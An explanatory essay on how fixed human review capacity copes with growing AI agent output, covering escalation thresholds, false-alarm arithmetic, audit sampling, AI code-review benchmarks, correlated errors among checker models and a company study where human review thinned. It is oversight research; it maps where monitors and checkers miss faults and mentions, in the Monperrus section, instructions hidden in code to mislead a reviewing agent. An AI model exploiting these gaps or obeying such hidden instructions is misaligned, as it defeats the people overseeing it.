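# Human review capacity and growing AI output: code, transactions, and systems that send only exceptions to people

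## What happens to a fixed review capacity when output grows

In human review, a qualified person examines a piece of work, or an action about to happen, and has the power to stop it. Software companies, banks, patent offices, hospitals and lawmakers rely on it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while those systems are in use. Human review worked tolerably well when people also needed time to produce the work, such as a patent application or a program, because reviewers could keep up with the volume. AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, remove that limit on volume. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites an estimate by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that autonomous coding agents raised the number of commits (saved code changes)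 by 180%. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) observes that oversight laws specify what reviewers must do but not how their capacity is to keep up.

A coding agent might rewrite the function that calculates sales tax for an online shop and submit its work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that waits for review before it joins the shared code. An engineer reads it, checks that refunds and foreign addresses still come out right, and approves it. If the shop then charges the wrong tax for a month, the engineer's approval is on record. Similarly, a purchasing agent might be about to order €60,000 of components for its company. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) works through a rule for this situation. The software holds any purchase order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves, changes or refuses it, and automatically refuses the order if nobody answers within 600 seconds. In both cases a person vouches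 for something that a machine prepared, and the agent can have the next change or order ready before that person has finished reading.

*Review capacity* is the number of items the available people can check properly in a given time. *Escalation* means passing an item or a pending action to a person for a decision, and the *escalation rate* is the share of all items passed on this way. With AI agents, escalation usually happens in the *agent harness*, the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its actions, and determines when to pause for a person's decision. The €50,000 rule is a simple test on an amount. Many systems instead compute a *risk score*, a numerical estimate of how likely an item is to cause harm, and escalate items that score above a chosen *threshold*. A *false alarm* is a harmless item that the system escalates. A *miss* is a harmful item that gets through because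 the system did not escalate it or the reviewer approved it. The *base rate* is the share of harmful items among all items. It is usually very small, which causes much of the difficulty.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats overseeing many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, in which an escalation rule has to balance the burden of interrupting a person against the risk of letting the agent act alone. How many interruptions an organisation can handle depends on its review capacity.

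### Backlogs and waiting times

Capacity is the number of reviewers times the hours each spends on review, divided by the time one item takes. Twenty-three people who review for eight hours a day at ten minutes an item can check 1,104 items a day. Eight hours of uninterrupted review is a generous assumption, so real teams will need more people than these examples suggest. Naito writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, meaning that the volume of items (V) times the reviewer time each one needs (L) must not exceed the reviewer time available (C).

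When more items arrive than a team can review, the backlog grows by the difference. If 1,200 items arrive every day and the team completes 1,104, the backlog grows by 96 a day and reaches 24,000 after a working year of 250 days. By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average wait is the backlog divided by the throughput, here almost 22 working days. An overload of under 9% has therefore turned a same-day check into a delay of more than four weeks, and the delay keeps growing.

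Waits become long well before that point. Items arrive irregularly and some take longer than others, so a queue can form even when the team has enough hours on average. An idle quarter of an hour on Monday does not help with a rush on Tuesday. Besanson models escalations as a standard queue with random arrivals, in which the expected wait is

W = P / (cμ − λ),

where λ is the number of escalations arriving per hour, c the number of reviewers, μ the number each can handle per hour, and P the probability that a new arrival has to wait at all. As λ approaches cμ the denominator approaches zero. For a single reviewer who needs ten minutes per item on average, the formula gives an average wait of 10 minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 90 minutes at 90%, and 16.5 hours at 99%. A pooled team does much better, because somebody is usually free: with 23 reviewers the wait is a little over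 two minutes at 90% and roughly forty at 99%. The curve has the same shape, only shifted. Agents that work in parallel and finish together would lengthen these waits, since the model assumes arrivals that are independent of one another.

If the purchasing manager takes ten minutes over each decision and is busy half the time, the average wait alone uses up the 600 seconds, and the software will refuse many legitimate orders that nobody has looked at. Besanson still defends refusal as the default, because letting orders through when nobody answers would switch off the safeguard whenever the load is heaviest. He also concludes that a threshold has to be set with staffing in mind. A lower threshold sends more items to the same people, waits rise faster than the number of items, and beyond some point the answers arrive too late to undo anything.

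### Ways to bring the load back within capacity

An organisation in this position can slow the inflow, add reviewers, spend less time on each item, automate some of the checking, or check only some of the items.

Institutions that take submissions from the public have begun to slow the inflow. Naito reports that in 2025 the computer-science section of arXiv, the repository where researchers post papers before publication, stopped taking review and position papers that had not passed peer review, and that in 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. Naito proposes estimating the burden of each submission from features software can count, such as claims, pages and references, capping the time reviewers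 spend, and making people who exceed their allowance wait. In simulations with assumed parameters, this postpones overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone, though most of the runs lose the advantage if submitters learn to get round it within about six years. A company that runs its own agents can slow the inflow more easily by running fewer of them, but it then gives up output that it bought the agents to produce.

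Hiring helps less than one might expect, and Naito shows why. Suppose the review load grows by a fraction g every year, compounding, while capacity grows by a fixed amount a each year, measured as a share of its starting level. Let s be the ratio of capacity to load at the start. Load then overtakes capacity after T years, where

T = [ln s + ln(1 + aT)] / ln(1 + g).

The initial slack and the hiring rate are both inside logarithms, so even large changes in them have little effect on T. At 30% annual growth, doubling the number of reviewers adds 2.6 years if there is no further hiring, and permanently cutting the load by 95% adds 11.4. The growth rate is in the denominator, so halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time that remains. Hiring prevents the overload only if the number of reviewers grows by at least the same percentage each year as output.

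Naito's mathematics is elementary, as he says, and his conclusion depends on the premise. He calls his model uncalibrated and restricts it to fields where anyone may submit work, no mechanical test can establish correctness, and errors do severe damage. Code inside a company only partly meets these conditions, because automated tests settle some questions and the company decides how many agents it runs. Output also doesn't compound forever, but a few years of rapid growth are enough to use up any ordinary margin of spare review capacity, and few organisations plan to double their number of senior engineers or fraud analysts every two or three years.

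When the number of items grows and the deadline stays the same, reviewers spend less time on each item without anyone deciding that they should. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners are allowed fewer hours per application after a promotion. Promoted examiners search less, grant more, and grant patents that are on average less likely to be valid. The number of reviews doesn't fall, so the loss of quality is hard for the organization to see.

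Bhati asks what independent reason there is to trust a change if one model writes it and another approves it. Yet if a person has to read every line, output is limited to what people can read. Bhati proposes varying the review with the risk. A dangerous change might need independent code analysis, tests, a reviewer who owns that part of the system, and a trial release to a few users, while a correction to the documentation needs far less. This is the policy of checking only some items, and how well it works depends on how accurately changes are sorted by risk.

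### A worked example with a rare harm

Suppose a system handles 100,000 items a day, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A detector scores every item and escalates those above a threshold to human reviewers. Its detection rate is 90%, so it flags 90 of the day's 100 harmful items. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. This is a good detector by the usual standards. Reviewing its 1,089 alerts at ten minutes each takes 181.5 hours a day, the work of about 23 full-time reviewers.

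The detector saves a lot of review work, since checking every item would take more than 2,000 people. Still, eleven out of twelve alerts are false alarms. Harmless items are so much more common than harmful ones that the 1% of them wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of harmful items caught. People told that a detector is right about 99% of harmless items tend to expect most of its alerts to be true, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

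Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how false alarms affect intrusion detection when break-ins are rare. He imagined a small installation with a million log records a day, two attempted break-ins that leave about ten records each, and one security officer who also has other duties. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop responding. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system far more than the detection rate does. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in break-ins. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate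 Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

If the volume grows tenfold, to a million items a day, with the same base rate, the unchanged detector produces 10,890 alerts and the organisation needs 227 reviewers. If the organisation keeps its 23 reviewers, the detector has to change. The table lists the possibilities, assuming for now that reviewers judge every alert correctly.

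| Situation | Alerts a day | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Harmful items not escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 items, 23 reviewers | 1,089 | 90% | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 items, same detector, 227 reviewers | 10,890 | 90% | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 items, 23 reviewers, same detection rate | 1,089 | 90% | 0.019% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 items, 23 reviewers, misses held at 10 | 1,089 | 99% | 0.010% | 10 |
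| 1,000,000 items, 23 reviewers, same detector with a higher threshold | 1,089 | 62% | 0.047% | 382 |

To keep the detection rate at 90%, the system must escalate 900 of the 1,000 harmful items. That leaves room for 189 false alarms among 999,000 harmless items, a rate of about 0.019%. A tenfold rise in volume therefore requires a false-alarm rate about 53 times lower. The rate must fall by more than volume rises because true alerts grow with volume and take up more of the fixed review capacity. At a little over twelve times the original volume, true alerts fill that capacity. Beyond that, even a detector with no false alarms could not maintain a 90% detection rate without overloading the reviewers.

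A team under pressure will probably raise the threshold first, because doing so costs no money. But Axelsson uses detection theory to show that a stricter test catches fewer intrusions as well as raising fewer false alarms. How many more it misses depends on how well the scores separate harmful from harmless items. The last row of the table assumes the textbook case in which both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, a threshold high enough to bring the alerts back to 1,089 lowers the detection rate to about 62%. Volume has risen tenfold, but the number of harmful items that pass unreviewed has risen 38-fold, from 10 a day to 382. Real scores will not follow these curves exactly, but raising the threshold lowers the detection rate of any ordinary detector. Cutting false alarms without lowering the detection rate requires a better detector, one that uses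 new information or a better model.

### Why the escalation rate has to fall

In general, if people can check C items a day and N items arrive, the escalation rate cannot stay above C/N for long without the backlog growing. If C is constant, doubling N halves the highest sustainable rate, and a tenfold rise cuts it to a tenth. In the example, it falls from about 1.1% to 0.11%. Naito proves a version of this for compound growth, in which the backlog stays bounded only if the share of demand admitted to review shrinks towards zero at the rate demand grows.

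If reviewers can check only C of N items, the other N − C pass unchecked. The number of harmful items among them is (N − C) times their error rate, which is close to N times that rate when C is small compared with N. To keep total harm from growing, the error rate among unchecked items must therefore fall about as fast as output rises. At 100,000 items a day, 10 harmful items among 98,911 unchecked ones is an error rate of about 1 in 9,900. At a million items a day, keeping the number at 10 requires an error rate of about 1 in 100,000.

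There are two ways to get there. The first is better sorting, which finds more of the harmful items within the same number of alerts. In the example, this requires a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate a hundred times lower than at the start. The second is for the agents to make fewer mistakes. If the base rate falls to 1 in 10,000 while the volume rises tenfold, the number of harmful items stays at 100 a day, and the detector can keep its 90% detection rate as long as it cuts its false-alarm rate to about 0.1%. This is much easier to achieve, so the reliability of the agents matters at least as much as the quality of the filter. But people tend to use agents more as the agents become more reliable, which increases the volume again.

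The severity of the worst errors should determine whether a firm judges harm by its rate or its total, and an average risk score can hide that severity. Where errors are minor, the rate seems the right measure. Ten times as many code changes may bring ten times the benefit, so a firm that accepted one fault per thousand changes last year has no obvious reason to demand one per ten thousand now. A payments company that budgets for losses as a share of turnover reasons in the same way. If the faults are misaligned buttons, a hundred of them are an annoyance. Naito argues that where errors are severe or irreversible, tolerance depends on the absolute number of consequential failures, which rises whenever volume grows faster than the error rate falls. That seems right for such errors. An outage that stops all payments for a day hurts the same customers however many good changes preceded it, and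 nobody would accept ten a year instead of one because output had grown.

### What an audit sample costs

All of these figures depend on knowing the detection rate. In practice, an organisation sees the alerts that prove true and the accidents that somebody traces to their cause, but not the harmful items that slipped through without visible consequences. It can estimate how many harmful items the system misses by having people check an *audit sample*, a random selection of the items that the system did not escalate.

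Misses are hard to find by auditing because they are so rare. In the original example, a reviewer of alerts finds a harmful item about every two hours. An auditor who samples the unescalated items at random finds one in every 9,900, which takes about 1,650 hours at ten minutes per item. Most audit samples will therefore contain no harmful items, and it is easy to read too much into that result.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed the same mistake among surgeons who reported series of operations without complications. If an event has not happened in n cases, where n is above 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. The chance that n random items are all clean is (1 − π)^n, where π is the true error rate. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives the exact form in *Statistical design considerations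 for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n for large n. A hundred clean items therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, while the rate in the example is already about 0.01%.

To support the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unchecked items are harmful, the auditors must check 30,000 random items and find no harmful ones. That takes 5,000 hours, or all 23 reviewers for 27 working days. A system whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would produce a clean sample of that size only one time in twenty, so a system's rate must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At ten times the volume, the tolerable rate falls to 1 in 100,000 and the sample grows to 300,000 items, which would take 50,000 hours, more than a working year for the whole team.

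Spreading the audit out reduces the number of reviewers it needs but makes the result less current. Auditing 100 items a day takes about two reviewers, who reach 30,000 items after 300 working days. By then the company will probably have replaced the model, the detector or both, so the early part of the sample comes from a system no longer in use. The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful item. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

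Sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses should be more common, finds some of them sooner. It does little to find harmful items that the detector scores low, which no adjustment of the threshold will catch. Auditing also uses the same fixed review capacity. If the team of 23 audits 100 items a day at the tenfold volume, it can review 989 alerts instead of 1,089. If 900 of those are true alerts, the highest false-alarm rate the team can handle drops from 0.019% to about 0.009%.

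## Will checking stay scarce, or can machines do it?

The arithmetic so far is for checking done by people. If machines could do it, review capacity would grow with computing power and most of the problem would go away. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will stay scarce while most other work gets cheaper. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Their model is theoretical and isn't estimated from data, so their conclusions depend entirely on its assumptions.

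### Two costs that move apart

The model starts from the premise that computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task. Catalini and colleagues write this cost as

c_A = H / (K × Q),

where H measures the complexity of the task, K is computing power and Q is the public and private knowledge that a model can draw on. Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating every task at once.

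The cost of verifying the result follows a different rule:

c_H = w × t / S.

Here w is the expert's wage, S is the expert's accumulated experience, and t is the feedback time, meaning the time before anyone can tell whether the result was right. Feedback takes milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. The formula includes the whole feedback time, not only the minutes an expert spends reading, because whoever signs off on the work stays liable until the result is known to be right or wrong. It does not include computing power. Experience lowers the cost, but experienced people charge more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, the best reviewers cost more per item.

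A firm automates a task when the cost of automating it, c_A, is below the wage it would otherwise pay. It verifies the result when the cost of checking, c_H, is below B, the most it is willing to spend on a check. The share of tasks cheap enough to automate is m_A, and the share cheap enough to verify is m_H. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, m_A − m_H, the measurability gap. They expect it to widen because computing power can grow almost without limit and human experience cannot.

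The gap only roughly measures danger. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents can cheaply do 40, people can afford to check 50, and 30 are in both groups. The gap is then minus 10 points, but agents can do 10 tasks that nobody can afford to check. If agents improve until they can do 80 tasks, 45 of which people can afford to check, the gap is plus 30 points and the number of unaffordable checks rises to 35. Catalini and colleagues accept that what matters is the number of tasks that agents can do but nobody can afford to check. These tasks make up one of four zones, shown here with an example of each.

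| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: correcting a tax calculation against known answers | Runaway risk zone: writing a five-year corporate strategy |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone: repairing a leaking pipe in an old house | Pure tacit zone: choosing which new company to back |

A corporate strategy is in the risk zone because an agent can write a persuasive one in minutes, but years may pass before anyone knows whether it was good.

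Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use agents in that zone, because the firm collects the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose one change in 1,000 contains a fault that does €100,000 of damage, and a check that would catch it costs €50 per change. The expected damage is €100 per change, so the check is worth making. But if customers bear 80% of the damage and are never compensated, the firm's own expected loss is €20 per change, and it saves a net €30 each time it skips the check. In the model, a firm's spending on verification falls towards the minimum as its liability approaches zero. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would reverse this. The argument seems sound for diffuse harms that nobody can trace, but weaker when a bad change takes down the firm's own systems.

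### Where future reviewers come from

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink, through what they call the missing junior loop. People learn to recognise bad work by doing the work themselves, and agents are taking over the routine tasks on which beginners used to learn. In the simple version of the model, experience changes each year by

M + P − dS,

where M is the time people spend on routine work, P the time they spend on simulated practice, and d the share of existing experience that is lost each year. In the long run, S settles at (M + P)/d. If agents take over half of the routine work and no practice replaces it, experience eventually falls by half, and at unchanged wages every check costs twice as much. The decline is slow. If 10% of experience is lost each year, it takes about seven years to get halfway, so a firm that stops hiring juniors sees the savings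 long before it sees the shortage.

The evidence for this is thin so far. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations. The decline was concentrated where AI replaces work, while employment held steady or grew where AI assists it. These findings fit the prediction, but the research measured employment, not the ability to review.

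The equation also makes the strong assumption that time spent reviewing adds nothing to S, so a person who checks agents' work all day learns nothing from it. Software teams have long valued code review partly because it spreads knowledge among colleagues, and a junior engineer who traces why an agent's change failed presumably learns something. How much they learn this way, compared with writing the code, is an open empirical question, and the size of the future shortage depends on the answer. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release on the model, adds that AI can train experts faster. Catalini and colleagues agree but see a limit, since agents can also learn any task that a simulator can reproduce perfectly.

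### What faster checks can establish

The same press release describes the time a person needs to check work as "fixed by biology". In the model, however, the feedback time t can fall, and software engineers have spent decades reducing it. Catalini and colleagues recognise this, calling it easy verification. For example, people can safely use a mathematical proof found by AI because checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. The question is how much ordinary work can be checked this way. Suppose the agent that rewrites an online shop's sales tax function has used the billing address, but the owner wants tax to depend on the delivery address.

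A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected answer. Thousands of tests can run in minutes, at almost no cost, but they show only that the program gives the expected answers for those inputs, not that the answers are right. If the agent also writes the tests, it will probably assume there too that tax depends on the billing address, and every test will pass. A test can check that the program does what the owner intended only if it comes from someone who knew what that was, such as an accountant who supplied twenty past orders with the correct tax.

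A type checker checks, without running the program, that each operation receives the kind of data it needs. It can rule out adding a price to a postcode and, if the programmers have defined euros and dollars as separate types, mixing the two currencies. These guarantees cover every possible run of the program, which no set of tests can achieve. But a billing address and a delivery address are usually the same type of data, so the shop's program passes even if it uses the wrong one.

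Formal proof is the most thorough kind of automated checking. Engineers write down a property in mathematical form, and software confirms that the program has this property for every input, given assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. If the property is "the total equals the price plus the tax, and the tax is never negative", the faulty program satisfies it, and so does a program that always charges zero tax. A better specification would mention the delivery address, but somebody has to notice that it is missing. People therefore have to review the specification instead of the program. This saves a lot of time when the specification is short and stable, as it is for a sorting routine, and much less when it is as long and disputed as a tax code.

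A staged release gives the change to a small share of customers first and extends it if nothing goes wrong. Unlike the other methods, it can reveal faults that nobody thought to specify, because real customers complain. But it reveals only faults that someone measures and that show up in time, and a tax error might not surface until the annual return. As with the statistics in the first section, 300 orders without a visible fault show only that the fault rate is probably below 1%. And if a fault pays a fraudster or leaks customer data, the first group of customers will already have suffered the harm by the time it is found.

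Checking can become far faster for anything people can express as a test, a type or a property, and one good specification can serve for thousands of later changes. This weakens the premise that verification cannot keep pace with AI output. Finding out what the user wanted in cases nobody has written down remains slow, as does learning about harms that take months to appear.

### Whether a person must approve every change

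In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end, for two reasons. First, developers at large organisations already spend 10 to 15% of their hours on review, and writing code faster only lengthens the queue. Second, human review gives little assurance. Earlier research at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and seldom catch deep errors in logic. Agent code tends to look right and pass its tests, so, he argues, people approve it without real scrutiny. In a later essay, Monperrus states the rule as "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". He proposes that an independent agent do the reviewing.

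His case against human review is stronger than his case for the replacement. The fact that people miss deep faults doesn't show that agents find them, and he presents no new data. Much of his evidence that agents are capable comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair known problems in Python projects and succeed if the project's tests pass. Someone has already noticed and described each of those problems, whereas a reviewer has to notice them unprompted. He concedes that agents may share the blind spots of the agents that wrote the code, and that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code itself, a problem nobody has fully solved. He would still have people review high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and anything an agent reports being unsure about. This is a system that escalates exceptions, the kind Meta has built for its own code.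 Like all such systems, it is weak when an agent overlooks a fault, because the agent then has no reason to report doubt.

The opposing case is about responsibility. In the essay *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher accepts that machines will review machine-written code before any person sees it. But he argues that machines cannot carry responsibility, so as long as people must answer for software, they have to be able to understand it. He would rather slow the inflow of code, and points to Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers do not already trust. He leaves open whether accountability might one day move from the engineer to the company, as it moved from the weaver to the factory.

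The two sides differ mainly over that possibility. Catalini and colleagues describe firms that would insure the results of agents' work, and such a firm could pay for failures even if nobody had read each change. That seems enough for a misaligned button, but when a medical device has a fault, compensation is a poor substitute for someone who understood the change and could have stopped it. Monperrus is right, though, that a signature from an engineer who has not understood the code adds no such protection.

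Human review of agent-written code has become more common, at least nominally. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, examined public projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human-written ones. However, for 40.1% of the agent-written requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written requests. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the comparison between the two groups reverses depending on whether this developer is counted as an independent reviewer.

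### How many defects AI reviewers find

The best recent measurement of AI reviewers is in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026). "Lights-off" means that AI both writes and reviews the code with almost no human supervision. They collected 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were discovered afterwards. Each AI reviewer received the project as it stood at the time, without being told that there was a bug, and wrote a ranked list of findings. A panel of three models judged whether any of the top five findings matched the known bug.

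The best reviewer, which used the model Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, in reviews that took about ten minutes and cost about $3 each. A model released five months earlier found 47.7%. For bugs that human reviewers had missed, the best result was 64.2%. That result, at a price far below an engineer's hourly wage, is a serious objection to the idea that only people can check.

Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private codebases at one company. Fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, and more of them required knowledge of the rest of the system. Across the leading models, 95.6% of runs opened the file with the defect, but only 56.2% diagnosed it correctly. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do, and the models did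 not notice that the code failed to do it.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. The best systems it tested found about a third of the known defects in 174 pull requests from Python projects, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%. Much of the difference comes from the models. Pereira and colleagues tested older and smaller ones, including GPT-5-mini, which Yang and colleagues also tested. GPT-5-mini found 33.7% of the defects in the better set-up used by Pereira and colleagues, and 33.4% of the bugs that surfaced after merging in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. The tasks and the software around the model differed, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the two benchmarks are about equally difficult and that the newer models really are better.

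Neither result gives a false-alarm rate, because every pull request in both benchmarks contains a known defect. The best reviewer wrote about six findings per pull request. If it writes nearly as many about harmless changes, a rule that sends every change with a finding to a person would escalate almost everything. A reviewer can also write mostly useful comments and still miss most defects. The judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, but it missed more than nine in ten defects.

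Yang and colleagues also calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. By the benchmark's design, human reviewers get credit for the half they caught in the past, and the agent adds 64.2% of the other half. The calculation assumes people would review as carefully as before once they knew an agent was checking too, and it leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. Yang and colleagues conclude that only narrow changes with minor consequences are ready for review without people.

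### When checkers make the same mistakes

Monperrus's main remedy for missed defects is to require several independent agents to approve each change. How well this works depends on how independent they are. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 300 of 1,000 faulty changes, close to the best result above. If their misses are unrelated, the second misses 30% of the 300 that the first let through, so 90 faulty changes get past both.

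Suppose instead that 200 of the faults rest on a misunderstanding all the models share, so none of them notices. Each checker misses one in eight of the other 800, which is 100, so it still misses 300 in total and scores the same when tested alone. Two such checkers together miss the 200 plus 1/64 of the 800, about 212.

| Number of checkers | Missed by all, unrelated errors | Missed by all, shared errors |
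|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 212 |
| 3 | 27 | 202 |
| 6 | fewer than 1 | 200 |

A team that measures each checker separately and multiplies the miss rates will believe that two checkers catch 91% of faults, when they actually catch 79%. Adding more checkers makes the team more confident but catches almost nothing new. Catalini and colleagues model this risk as a penalty for using AI to verify AI, but they assume the size of the penalty.

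Measurements in several fields suggest that different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they come from the same developer or are more accurate. Better models may therefore be worse at catching one another's errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters.

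The overlap varies between pairs of models. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gives correlations from about 0.38 to 0.65 on everyday calculations. The shared-error example above corresponds to 0.58. Part of any such correlation arises because some questions are harder for everyone, including people. Law exams, forecasts and sums also differ from code review, where a reviewer can sometimes prove a suspicion by running the program.

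The most direct evidence on code is an experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which an agent merged the findings of three reviews by other agents into one list. Averaged over both halves of the benchmark, three runs of the same model found about 61% of the bugs, three different models from two companies found about 60%, and a single run found 57%. Both pooled versions cost more than three times as much as the single run. Using different models did not improve on repeating the same one, perhaps because the models' findings overlap or because the merging agent discarded good findings. Instructing the reviewer to report more findings helped more than pooling did, at little extra cost.

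The overlap may be worse when AI has written the code, because a model that misreads a requirement while writing is likely to misread it again while reviewing. Many of the benchmark's bugs predate coding agents and were made by people, so detection rates on them may be too high for code that agents wrote, though neither benchmark tests this.

A second checker is therefore useful mainly because it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example with shared errors, adding a second AI checker that catches 70% of all faults leaves 212 undetected. Adding a person who catches only half, but whose errors are independent of the model's, leaves 150. The accountant's twenty past orders could also help because they come from outside the model. The person's advantage shrinks if she reads the AI's verdict first and lets it guide her.

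## What happened to code review inside companies

When agents write code faster than a company's engineers can review it, the company can let the changes wait or let more of them through with less scrutiny. Two studies from 2026 measured what companies did, and their results seem to conflict. At a company that had told its engineers to double their output, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes and commented on a much smaller share. Across the 655 firms in the other study, review became slower and reviewers commented more. The difference probably comes mainly from how fast the number of changes grew.

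### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limit on the use of AI tools and had many new code repositories, so the paper treats its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

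The developers started using AI tools at different times, and He and colleagues used those dates to separate the tools' effect from other changes at the company. For example, one developer might start in March and go from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%. Over the same period, developers whose use of AI has not changed might go from 20 to 22, perhaps because of a product launch. Their 10% rise is an estimate of what would have happened without the tool, so the tool's estimated effect is 1.30/1.10, a rise of about 18%. A developer who starts in September is compared in the same way with colleagues in those months. Averaging over all 451 developers who adopted the tools gives a *staggered difference-in-differences* estimate. "Difference-in-differences" refers to subtracting one change over time from another, and "staggered" refers to the different starting dates.

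The method compares each developer with their own past, so it does not matter that the early adopters were already unusually productive. It does assume that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Their output tracked that trend in the months before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. Developers who began working longer hours in the same month they took up AI would still distort the result, but He and colleagues calculate that extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

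In the preferred model, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and was 46% higher at the level of use that developers had reached by April 2026. In other versions of the analysis, the average effect ranges from 14% to 42%, and one of the lower estimates is not statistically significant, so it is clearer that output rose than by how much. The unadjusted number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the company reached its target in the tenth month.

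He and colleagues report the company-wide review figures as simple trends, without such a comparison, so other changes at the company could explain part of them.

### Where the extra pull requests went

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer probably more than doubled.

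The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, overtaking human review soon after the mandate. People also wrote review comments on fewer pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%. *Silent approvals*, in which a person approves the change without writing anything, stayed at about half of pull requests.

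The total number of pull requests more than tripled, so the shares alone don't show how the counts changed. The table applies the shares to 1,000 pull requests before the mandate and to the corresponding 3,100 after it.

| Human review | Before, out of 1,000 | April 2026, out of 3,100 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 390 | about 650 | 1.7-fold |
| Silent approval only | 500 | about 1,460 | 2.9-fold |
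| None | 110 | about 990 | 9-fold |

The number of pull requests that people commented on grew only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. If every reviewer had written as many commented reviews as before, the share of pull requests with a comment would have fallen to about 19%, which is 1.5/3.1 of its old level. It actually fell to 21%. The number of commented reviews per person therefore stayed almost constant, as the capacity limit in the first section assumes.

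Reviewers seem to have had limited time for careful reading and to have approved the other changes without reading them closely. Cleaner code could also explain the silent approvals, because a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing wrong, and an AI reviewer may already have removed the small problems that people used to comment on. But this seems less likely, because cleaner code would have had to offset the doubled load almost exactly to keep the number of commented reviews per person the same.

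He and colleagues also measured the time merged pull requests took from first commit to merge. The 90th percentile rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and fell again in early 2026. For pull requests with a written human comment, however, it peaked at about 114 hours and then stayed around 73, above the 63 hours before the surge. The company shortened the overall wait by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review. Late in the period, it also began approving some changes automatically after an AI review.

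### What the revert rate misses

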